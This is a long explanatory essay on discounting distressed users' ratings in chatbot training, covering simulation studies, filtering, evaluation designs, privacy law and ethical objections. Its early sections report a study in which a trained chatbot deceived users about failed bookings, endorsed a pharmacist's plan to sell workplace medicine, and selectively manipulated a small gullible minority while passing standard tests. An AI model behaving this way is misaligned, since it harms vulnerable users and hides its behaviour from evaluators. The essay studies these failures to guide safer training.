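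Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets considered selling medicine from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

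In these first runs, every user rewarded bad answers. In the therapy setting, the team then made only some users susceptible. They gave the chatbot notes describing these users as gullible or overly dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

The chatbot learned to target gullible users even when nothing labelled them as gullible. In further runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the researchers made the users' notes differ only in saying that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target those who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out the difference during the conversation, it gave harmful answers to 75 percent of gullible users and 20 percent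 of the rest. Harmful behavior learned from one group can therefore spread to others when the cues are weak.

### What filtering and safety data did

Williams and colleagues next tried to remove harmful examples from training. They used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation and veto those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with anything above 2 rejected, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best or solved the problem.

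Filtering failed in two ways. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to steer users away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though it had access to the hidden error and its instructions named hiding errors as deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline examples that the filter had let through and took the behavior in them further.

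That second failure is a risk for any discount with a threshold. If a developer excludes ratings only from severe cases, mildly elated or mildly dependent users will still reward slightly too much agreement. The chatbot may then learn to agree too much in severe cases as well.

The researchers added safety data from two public data sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. With 2 percent susceptible users and no safety data, the chatbot scored no differently on those tests from the original model, so a developer who relied on them would have seen nothing wrong.

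These filters judged the chatbot's answers. The team did not test the proposal here, which is to exclude ratings based on the type of user who gave them. Excluding every susceptible user's ratings would probably have worked in the simulation, since the other users rewarded good advice. But if 2 percent of users were susceptible and a detector caught 80 percent of them, the rest would still give about 0.4 percent of the ratings. The chatbot's targeting of susceptible users had shown little sign of weakening as their share fell to 2 percent, so 0.4 percent might still be enough for it to learn to target them.

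The simulation also made the problem behavior easy to learn. The model playing susceptible users followed instructions on how to rate, and user approval was the only reward in the main runs, whereas developers normally combine it with others. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to single out a small group, but it doesn't establish how often training on real ratings would have this effect.

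### Later evidence

Repeating the experiment on a susceptible minority with real users would be costly and ethically difficult, and apparently nobody has done it. More recent work supports parts of the original finding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 current models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a matching user profile appeared directly before the question. The profiles were synthetic, but similar notes about a user now accompany many real conversations.

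In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The model predicts 39 kinds of user behavior, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or coming back within days. They could then select answers for any mix of these behaviors and test the result on simulated users.

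Selecting only for user agreement raised the share of exchanges in which users agreed by 7.3 percentage points. Signs of distress fell by 1.8 points, and users' messages became about three words shorter. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people were disclosing less rather than doing better. A developer should therefore not judge a discounting rule by whether the distress classifier flags fewer conversations afterward, because a chatbot that discourages people from opening up would also lower that number.

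### Two findings about the value of user feedback

The more information ratings contain that the developer couldn't get elsewhere, the more the model loses without them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with written complaints. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and made four flawed versions of each, every one with a different kind of error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an essential detail. Two language models then revised the 2,000 flawed answers, once with a complaint that explained the fix and once without. The stronger model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with the complaint and 86.3 percent without it.

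The difference was larger for 1,000 complaints from real chat logs. The stronger model resolved the issue 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it, while the weaker model resolved it 53 percent of the time with the complaint and 26 percent without it. Yet when only the revision based on the complaint had resolved the issue, a language model judge preferred that revision in 34 percent of the stronger model's cases and 54 percent of the weaker model's.

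A thumbs down gives much less information than a written complaint. The closest equivalent in the study is a message saying only that the answer was wrong. On a smaller sample of inserted errors, this message raised the stronger model's success rate from 86.3 to 89.7 percent and the weaker model's from 49.2 to 59.5 percent.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reached a less hopeful conclusion a year earlier. In two collections of chat logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, partly because users praised answers that a chatbot should have refused to give. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. For Vicuna-7B, trained on rewrites from one collection, taking the complaints into account raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but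 lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on a harder set drawn from real use.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the earlier doubts about feedback to faulty judging. One result in the 2025 work fits that explanation. When a reward model compared a rewrite based on the complaint with a fresh answer, it scored the rewrite higher 19 percent of the time if its input left out the complaint and 48 percent if the complaint was included, which is still short of a majority. The judging in the 2026 study has the opposite weakness, because it counted an issue in the real logs as resolved if the revision addressed the complaint, whether or not the complaint was justified. Its automatic verdicts on these logs also agreed only weakly with a human's.

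Both findings can be true, because complaints that say what went wrong are more informative than praise. A user who writes "I called that number and nobody answered" reports a fact that no model could infer from the conversation. Someone who thanks the chatbot for confirming a delusion reveals little more than that they liked the answer. Neither study covered users in distress, who may also complain about a good answer because they didn't want to hear it.

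A developer could therefore exclude a flagged rating from the reward but still have someone read the complaint. If the complaint is justified, a clinician can write or choose a better answer for training. This avoids punishing grounding answers, as counting every complaint automatically did in the earlier example.

### What can fill the gap

Clinicians can write reference answers for any situations a developer chooses, including rare ones. In Rein and colleagues' study, answers that clinicians had written or revised met 98.7 percent of the weighted criteria, compared with 71.4 percent for the median model. The comparison favors the clinicians, because they could see the criteria and mostly started from a model's draft. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that general users tended to rate models' answers above those of licensed therapists, even when they could tell which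 was which, so a clinically sound answer can still put off the person it is meant for.

Expert ratings are cheaper than expert-written answers and can cover what the current chatbot produces. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Their agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.77. But in 27.5 percent of disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

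Language models can produce ratings at much larger scale, but the results need careful checking. An early automatic judge described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) never gave the worst grade and gave the top one 88 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for clinicians. Rein and colleagues did better with a panel of three models, chosen from 455 combinations by comparing each with clinicians' labels. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other.

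Such a panel needs the clinicians' criteria. When the team showed models one of their own replies that failed a criterion next to a reply that met it, the models mostly preferred their own, even though they could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was. A developer who replaced the discounted ratings with a model's unguided preferences could reinforce the omissions that clinicians want to correct.

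Of these substitutes, only follow-up ratings record what users think later, but people in the worst condition may be the least likely to reply. Zhu and colleagues avoided using a standard depression questionnaire as their outcome because it burdens users and many drop out, which biases the results. They used return visits as the long-term outcome, alongside signs of progress, but dependent users also return.

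Expert ratings seem to be the best main substitute, with written answers for the rarest and most dangerous situations. Developers could then check the experts' choices with a small follow-up survey.

### A test that would settle it

A developer with real ratings could test discounting directly by training three versions of the same chatbot from the same starting point, with the same prompts and other rewards. One would use all the ratings, one would exclude the flagged ratings, and one would exclude the same number at random. The random version is necessary because training on fewer ratings might change the chatbot regardless of which ratings were removed. To test down-weighting, the developer would reduce the weight of the flagged ratings in the second version and give the same reduced weight to an equal number of randomly chosen ratings in the third.

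Excluding flagged ratings also removes much of the data on subjects such as illness and grief. The developer could therefore train a fourth version of the model, excluding an equal number of unflagged ratings on the same subjects instead. If that had the same effect, the cause would be the loss of data on those subjects rather than the users' mental state.

Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should repeat each version several times with different random seeds. The main comparison could then come out in several ways:

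| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The version without flagged ratings does better than both others | Those ratings were teaching harmful answers |
| It and the random version improve equally | Using fewer ratings helped, whoever left them |
| All three do equally well | The flagged ratings had too little influence to matter |
| It validates less but is colder or less useful in a crisis | Calmer users' preferences did not carry over |

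Each version would answer the same set of held-out conversations, so no user in crisis would have to talk to an untested chatbot. The set should cover mania, delusion, dependency and suicidal crisis. It should also include carers and ordinary excited users, to show whether the chatbot has become too cautious. The developer should report results separately for each condition and severity level. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), models' scores fell only modestly between routine and near-crisis cases but collapsed when the risk was immediate, which an overall average would have hidden. Only 6 of the 250 test cases involved immediate risk, so a new test would need many more of them.

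Clinicians would judge the answers without knowing which version produced them, and so would people who have been through mania, psychosis, suicidal crisis or dependency on a chatbot and are now well enough to look back on it. The second group may notice faults that clinicians overlook, such as a tone that would have made them close the app. They can also catch factual errors. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a study of people who had experienced depression, one participant recalled ChatGPT claiming that about 80 percent of people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide, and suspected that it had confused attempts with deaths. The developer should publish the two groups' verdicts separately, because any disagreement between them would also be a result worth reporting.

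A large company could afford the test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 conversations per version. If three clinicians judge each answer, testing three versions, each trained once, would take roughly 3,900 judgments. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent would take about 2,300 conversations per version.

Automatic measures could supplement the human judges. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two suitable ones, covering signs of delusion, psychosis or mania and unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. For each, language models grade whether answers avoid content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Between the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on the delusion, psychosis and mania measure and from 50.7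 to 97.6 percent on the emotional reliance measure. OpenAI built both from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the low starting scores don't reflect ordinary use.

These measures would probably show whether discounting makes the model less likely to validate delusions, but a cold refusal could pass both. The developer would also need to measure active help, for example with the DistressBench criteria for calming the situation and pointing to suitable support.

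Researchers outside the companies could first run a cheaper version using the published code from Williams and colleagues' simulation, which identifies exactly which users are susceptible. They could exclude 50, 80 or 95 percent of those users' ratings to see how many must be removed before the chatbot stops targeting them. Some of the susceptible users should also give a thumbs down to cold or useless answers, so that the simulation could show what the chatbot loses when useful criticism is excluded along with harmful approval.

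## Privacy costs of screening conversations for mental state

Any form of discounting ratings by mental state requires a program to read private conversations for signs of illness. The company already holds those conversations, but screening adds a short judgment about the person, which is easier to search, share and misuse than a long transcript.

### What a rating hands over

When a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, the developer receives the surrounding conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years. OpenAI may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training, and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made the same exception for feedback. Anthropic unlinks rated conversations from user IDs, which helps, but people in distress often name themselves, their relatives or their doctor.

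Discounting would add several steps, each with its own risk:

| Step | What the developer then holds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reads the rated conversation | Another copy of the text, perhaps in the classifier's logs | The copy outlasts the original |
| The classifier infers a mental state | A score, perhaps with written reasons | A wrong or unwanted diagnosis |
| The developer stores a flag or weight | A searchable list of conversations or people | Advertising, account restrictions, legal demands |
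| Staff review a sample | Notes and corrected labels | A stranger reads about someone's crisis and may recognize them |
| The reward model trains on the ratings | Training files with weights | Anyone with the files can work out the flags |

A table of mental-state scores lets someone find manic users with one query instead of reading through five years of transcripts. This difference in effort is shrinking, because anyone who has the transcripts can now use a cheap language model to produce the same scores. Stored scores add the most risk when they are kept longer than the transcripts, or when more people can see them than can see the transcripts.

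Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its figure of 800 million weekly users, which together imply about 560,000 people a week. Discounting requires screening only rated conversations, so it would flag far fewer people. If 1 in 100 of those 560,000 left a rating in a given week, a perfect classifier would flag 5,600. A real classifier would miss some of them and wrongly flag some people who were well.

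### How a flag could be reused

Advertisers could use a mania score to target people in a manic episode, who may spend freely. EU law limits this kind of reuse. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a social network cannot use all its personal data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data, according to Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in case C-446/21*.

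A company's own safety team might also want the flag, which it could use to shorten sessions for users who seem dependent or block some features for users who seem manic. Either might be kind, but the user would face consequences from a flag that the developer designed for adjusting training data, where an individual mistake hardly matters.

Courts, police and opposing lawyers could also demand the mental-state flag. In a custody dispute, a line reading "mania, 0.9" would be far easier to use as evidence than months of chat, and would probably do more damage than it should.

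OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes ChatGPT keeps about earlier signs of danger, are an example of stored inferences with limits on their use. OpenAI does not use them for general personalization, and mental health experts advised on when to create them and how long ChatGPT should consider them. The company says it may explore similar methods for other risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. That would extend the method without reusing the existing notes, but a developer that has built a system to record one kind of risk will often find reasons to record others.

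Staff review is harder to avoid, because someone has to check the classifier. In Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labeled 100 conversations to check Claude's classifications. The conversations came from users who had opted in to providing data, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Submitting feedback therefore counted as permission for a person to read the conversation, which few users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are likely to expect.

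To confirm that the screening rarely flags conversations by mistake, staff would have to read thousands of private exchanges in which nothing was wrong. To check whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, the developer would also need information about users' race or disability that it perhaps shouldn't collect.

### The paradox of excluding crisis conversations

Excluding a suicidal user's messages from training can protect that user's privacy, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text and can't memorize messages they weren't trained on. But to exclude those messages, the developer has to work out which users seem suicidal.

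Screening can create information that the user never gave. Someone may tell a chatbot about three sleepless nights and a new business but deliberately leave out a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. After screening, the company may also have a record that the person is probably manic. That record may be false, and the person has no easy way to find out that it exists.

Excluding only the rating also gives users limited protection, because the developer could still use the conversation as a source of prompts for reinforcement learning or examples for another stage of training. To keep what the user disclosed out of the chatbot, the developer has to remove the transcript from every training set. Down-weighting the rating does not provide this protection, because the reward model is still trained on the whole conversation.

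Whether excluding a conversation helps or harms the user's privacy depends mostly on what the developer deletes. The user has more privacy than under ordinary training on ratings if the developer deletes the transcript and the score moments after the classifier runs, and less if it keeps both for audits. However, immediate deletion prevents the developer from checking for mistakes or asking the user again once they are well.

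### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing certain kinds of sensitive data unless an exception applies. The list in Article 9, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, includes "data concerning health", which the regulation defines to include mental health.

In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice extended the Article 9 prohibition to inferences in case C-184/20. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required declarations of interests, including the name of the person's partner, to be published online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* quotes the court's ruling that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information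 concerning a natural person". Article 9 also covers health data. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a company that processes such data needs an exception under Article 9 in addition to the legal basis that Article 6 requires for all personal data.

On this reading, a rated conversation about suicidal thoughts is health data even before a classifier processes it, and a mania score attached to an identifiable user is a clearer case still. Two later rulings support this view. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct or the company meant to obtain it, so a false flag is covered too. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the buyer was only probably the person taking them. A developer would therefore struggle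 to argue that a 0.7 probability of mania is too uncertain to count as health data.

Other points remain open for a flag that a developer uses only to weight training data:

- **Whether the user is identifiable.** If nobody can reasonably connect a conversation to a person, the GDPR does not apply to it. Removing the user ID may not be enough when the text names the user's employer and children.
- **Whether every flag concerns health.** Suicidal intent and psychosis surely do. Grief is not an illness, and a dependency score could describe a habit as easily as a disorder.
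- **Which exception applies.** Explicit consent is the clearest. A thumbs up gives an opinion about an answer and can hardly count as explicit consent to a psychiatric screen. A developer might claim the exception for scientific research, but that needs a basis in EU or national law, and improving a commercial product is an awkward fit.

Using the flag only to discount ratings does help the developer with the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions, which cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Giving a rating less weight in training has no such effect, but restricting the person's account because of the same flag might.

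### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The proposed text, which the European dentists' association CED (2026) quotes, would require a company to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. The company would also have to remove any such data it still found in its training sets, with a separate rule for cases where removal takes disproportionate effort.

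The member states agreed on their own position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their version allows sensitive data in training data only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The company must delete any sensitive data it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

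This would treat deleting conversations differently from giving them less weight. A company can hardly delete sensitive data without looking for them, so screening in order to delete fits the purpose of the exception. But a developer that flags a conversation as manic and keeps it at a quarter of the usual weight has identified health data and continued to use them.

An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated May 21, was stricter in its explanatory text. Under that text, the exception would not cover sensitive data that users provide through prompts, which would rule out most of what people tell a chatbot. It also would not apply where a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose. A distress classifier needs such data by definition, so its developer would have to rely on the existing exceptions, such as explicit consent.

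The same draft would help companies justify discounting under Article 6, which lets a company rely on its "legitimate interest" if the user's interests do not outweigh it. Under the draft, the company could point to benefits for users and society, including safe outputs. It could fairly claim that discounting provides such benefits, but it would still need an exception under Article 9.

The October position would name legitimate interest in the GDPR as a legal basis for AI training. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would then automatically prevail, even for chats from years ago, and that the safeguards only repeat existing law. KIberblick, however, reads the text as keeping the balancing test and the right to object. If that right applies to all AI training, a user could presumably invoke it for a rated conversation too. That would be hard to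 reconcile with OpenAI's practice of training on ratings from people who have opted out.

None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate, and the current Article 9 applies until they finish.

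### Washington's law on consumer health data

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and its federal rules on medical privacy mainly bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers other companies that handle health information about people in the state.

The act's definition of consumer health data includes a person's mental health status and health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. Inferring such data counts as collecting it. A company may collect the data only with the consumer's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service that the consumer requested.

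A crisis banner could plausibly count as part of the service the user requested. Weighting a rating to train a future model is harder to describe that way, because it doesn't change the answer the user receives. A cautious developer would ask for consent. A developer could also argue that it had de-identified the conversations, since the act exempts data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, but that depends on what the user wrote. Consumers can sue under the act, so misreading it could be expensive.

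### Facebook and Crisis Text Line

In 2017, Facebook began using software to detect signs of suicide risk in posts. It extended the system to most of the world but left out the EU because of data protection law. In 2020, it brought part of the technology to Europe to remove posts about self-harm or make them less visible. Unlike elsewhere, it did not send these posts to reviewers who could get the person help.

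So in Europe the company went ahead with the use that affected content but held back the one meant to help the person who wrote it. Discounting a rating resembles the first use. It has little direct effect on the user, which makes it easier to defend as harmless. But it also does nothing for someone in danger, so a developer cannot justify it as an emergency measure.

In the other precedent, Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that offers counseling by text message, shared anonymized conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had spun off to sell customer service software. Users had agreed to terms that disclosed data sharing. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, a public backlash led Crisis Text Line to end it within days.

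Reusing what people had written in a crisis was not acceptable, even with names removed and the practice mentioned in the terms. A chatbot developer with a large set of conversations labeled for mania and suicidal intent would hold similar data, and makers of mental health products might pay well for it.

### Ways to lower the cost

Developers can best protect privacy by not inferring users' mental states at all. They can instead cap each user's total influence or give user approval a small weight alongside experts' ratings, since neither method requires a judgment about health. A developer that still wants to discount ratings by mental state can reduce the privacy risk in several ways.

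#### Opt-in

The developer could ask users, at a calm moment and separately from the thumbs-up or thumbs-down prompt, whether it may screen their rated conversations. Their consent would give it the clearest legal basis in the EU and Washington. But if it counted ratings in full from users who didn't agree, the discount would probably fail. In the earlier invented example, the developer had to exclude more than three-quarters of distressed users' ratings for the discount to work. With a classifier that catches 80 percent of cases, about 94 percent of distressed users would have to opt in.

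Training only on ratings from people who agreed to screening would solve that problem. But the developer would have fewer ratings, from a group that might differ from other users. It would also still hold health inferences about the people who agreed.

#### Computing the weight without storing a flag

Even if a program discards a conversation's score after calculating the weight, the weight often reveals the score. If flagged ratings count for 0.25 and all others for 1, anyone who can see the weights can tell which ratings were flagged. The sliding weight of 1 − *z* is worse, because a weight of 0.1 reveals a probability of exactly 0.9.

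Random selection avoids this. Instead of giving a flagged rating a weight of 0.25, the program keeps it with a probability of 25 percent and otherwise drops it. The average effect on training is the same, and the file contains no weights. Someone who compared the file with the original ratings could still see which ones were missing, so the program should also drop some ordinary ratings at random. Suppose it excludes every flagged rating, which make up a share *f* of the total, and drops a share *d* of the rest. The chance that a missing rating was flagged is then

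*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*d*]

If the developer removes the 1 percent of ratings that are flagged and a random tenth of the others, the chance that a removed rating had been flagged is about 9 percent. Without the random removals, it would be 100 percent. The developer loses a tenth of its ordinary ratings in exchange for that protection. It would also have to keep the scores out of the classifier's logs, and the transcripts would remain as revealing as before.

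#### Short retention

Deleting scores as soon as a training run ends limits what a thief, a lawyer or new management can obtain. It also removes evidence an auditor would need, though the developer could keep totals, such as the number of ratings excluded for each condition.

A court can order a developer to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, and the obligation lasted until September. Never saving a conversation's mental-state score to disk is therefore safer than saving it and planning to delete it after 30 days.

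#### Aggregate analysis with Clio

Anthropic's Clio is a system for studying conversations without staff reading them. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, and a program groups similar descriptions. A model then summarizes each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small. In the prompts in its appendix, Anthropic tells the first model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns. Sharma and colleagues used Clio for their 1.5 million ordinary conversations and say that nobody viewed user data without permission.

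The protection applies to what staff see at the end, but a model still reads and labels individual conversations earlier. For the appendix, Claude judged whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user, looking for signs such as mental health problems and strong feelings. If Anthropic kept those labels with the transcripts, the labels would expose people much as a distress flag would.

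Outsiders see only the summaries a company publishes. Raicu quotes Steven Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that makes them look good. An independent auditor could check whether the company deletes the individual labels.

Clio's results describe groups, so a developer cannot use them directly to set the weight of one person's rating. A developer could use them to find subjects, such as secret messages or sudden scientific breakthroughs, on which users often approve of harmful answers, and then reduce the weight of every rating on those subjects. The stored label would describe the conversation's subject instead of the user's state of mind. Some subjects still reveal a lot about the user, since most people who ask about the side effects of an antipsychotic take one or live with someone who does. The developer would also discount ratings from carers, novelists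 and working physicists who discuss the same subjects as people who are unwell.

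## The objection that discounting silences vulnerable users

Some people would object to discounting on principle, even if the detector were accurate, the weight sensible and the privacy rules strict. People with mental illness already struggle to get others to believe them, and some have only a chatbot to talk to late at night. The objectors would say that giving their ratings less weight because of how they seem, without telling them, continues a long history of treating their views as symptoms.

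The objection combines three charges that need separate answers: discounting is paternalistic, it treats these users as less credible than they are, and it denies them a say in a system they rely on.

### Overriding a judgment for the person's own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it is supposed to benefit them. Discounting a user's rating clearly meets the consent condition, which covers people who don't know that anyone is interfering.

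The other two conditions are harder to meet. The user can still ask for anything, and the discount doesn't change the answers in that conversation. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend for the child's benefit. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with the child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy. Users likewise have no obvious claim to have their ratings given a particular weight, and developers already balance those ratings against safety and helpfulness scores.

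The developer's reason for discounting these ratings also mostly concerns other people. A rating helps train a model that will answer millions of users, and the rater may have recovered or stopped using the chatbot by then. If manic users' approval would make the chatbot flatter everyone, discounting that approval protects the other users.

That reply covers only some of the people whom discounting protects. Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* describes an "impure" form of paternalism, in which the state restricts one group to protect another from a harm that people in the second group could avoid if they chose. For example, a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who want to buy them. Restricting pollution is different because its victims can't avoid it.

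A user who would prefer a grounding answer but gets flattery is like the victim of pollution. A future manic user who would be delighted by flattery is more like the smoker, so protecting that user is still paternalistic, even if the discounted ratings came from someone else. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some of the people whose freedom it restricts do not benefit.

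Even philosophers who distrust paternalism allow some of it. Joel Feinberg opposed the doctrine that preventing people from harming themselves is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. But in a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted that the state may stop people from harming themselves when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. That standard permits state coercion, so it should be more than enough to justify discounting a rating.

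Approval given during psychosis or severe mania could meet Feinberg's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float with one who jumps because he values spontaneity. A user who praises a chatbot for agreeing that aircraft are stealing their thoughts resembles the first man, who is mistaken about a fact. A lonely user who praises a warm reply may not be mistaken about anything. The standard therefore supports discounting for mania and psychosis much more strongly than for grief or loneliness. Dependency falls in between, since some dependent users know what they are doing and others wish they could stop.

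Feinberg's view also requires whoever intervenes to respect the choice if it proves to be voluntary. A developer who discounts a rating would therefore have to find out whether the user gave it voluntarily and, if so, restore its full weight. A permanent discount based on a classifier's score omits this check.

In *On Liberty*, the classic attack on paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that people who interfere in someone else's affairs rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and are easily misapplied to the individual even when they are right. This objection applies well to a distress classifier. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that choosing for oneself has value whatever the result, but it has less force here because a user who gives a thumbs up is deciding almost nothing about their own life.

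### What people want once they are well

Some people with bipolar disorder ask others in advance to overrule them. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person consents while well to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis, and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers. A member of the treatment team also signs it, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

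Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, write that people who know mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may prefer to let others they trust enforce treatment, however traumatic that is. In a UK survey analyzed in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a large majority of respondents supported self-binding directives, mostly because they recognized that illness distorted their thinking.

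These people do not treat what they want during mania as decisive. If they would accept compulsory treatment for that reason, they would presumably also accept having a thumbs-up they gave while manic discounted.

But a self-binding directive has authority because the person wrote it. Dworkin similarly distinguishes Odysseus, who ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, from a child whose parents can only bet that the child will one day agree with them. A developer that discounts ratings from adults who never signed a directive is also betting that they will later agree. Some people with bipolar disorder reject self-binding directives, and the developer would be overruling them too.

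Directives also have a timing problem, because they do the most good early in an episode, when it is hardest to be sure that the person's judgment is impaired. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts usually take effect when the patient is most likely still legally competent. A classifier would have the same problem. With a low threshold, it would catch more early mania but also discount more ratings from people who are simply having a very good week.

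### Giving a person's word less credit

Fricker (2007) describes testimonial injustice, a wrong that occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury convicts a Black man despite clear evidence of his innocence because prejudice keeps the jurors from believing him. A developer that gives a flagged rating a weight of 0.25 could be said to show the same kind of disbelief toward the user who gave it.

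Fricker's account also provides the developer's best defense. She thinks a hearer should match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, so doubt that follows the evidence is not unjust. Honest mistakes aren't unjust either. She imagines a philosopher who mistakes a medical ethicist for a doctor and therefore gives too little credit to his views on ethics. Fricker argues that even if the philosopher had looked him up carelessly, she would have made a stupid mistake but would not have wronged him as a knower, because that requires prejudice.

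The developer can also accept that a manic user sincerely liked the answer, and doubt only the further inference that it was good.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) give an example of this gap in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*. A patient with paranoid schizophrenia tells a chatbot that a cartel is after him, and the chatbot suggests calling the police or going into hiding. That advice would suit most people who wrote such a message, and the patient may find it appropriate, but it can reinforce his delusion. A developer can recognize this without thinking less of him. Garcia and colleagues also point out that a chatbot usually can't tell from the message whether the cartel is real, and a distress classifier has the same problem.

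This defense works fairly well for delusions but poorly for distress in general, because no published study shows that distressed users' ratings are less reliable than other people's. Ordinary participants in experiments also preferred flattery. The evidence therefore doesn't support cutting a grieving widow's rating to a quarter of its weight while counting a cheerful user's approval of flattery in full.

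The unequal treatment matters more in a reward model than in conversation. Fricker argues that credibility is not generally scarce, since a hearer can believe one speaker without believing another less. But a reward model predicts something close to a weighted average of approval, so giving a vulnerable user's rating less weight gives everyone else's more influence.

Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that psychiatric patients are especially likely to suffer this kind of injustice. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton saw a young man on an acute ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader. The consultant took this for a grandiose delusion, but it was true. In another case, a hospital detained a former nun who burned incense at home to drive away evil spirits. A tribunal found no evidence of psychosis, concluded that her beliefs were compatible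 with her faith, and ended the detention.

They recommend that doctors believe psychiatric patients unless there is good reason not to. They also warn against dismissing everything a person believes because one belief is delusional. A developer makes that mistake if it excludes every rating in a flagged conversation. A man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him can still tell whether the chatbot fixed his spreadsheet.

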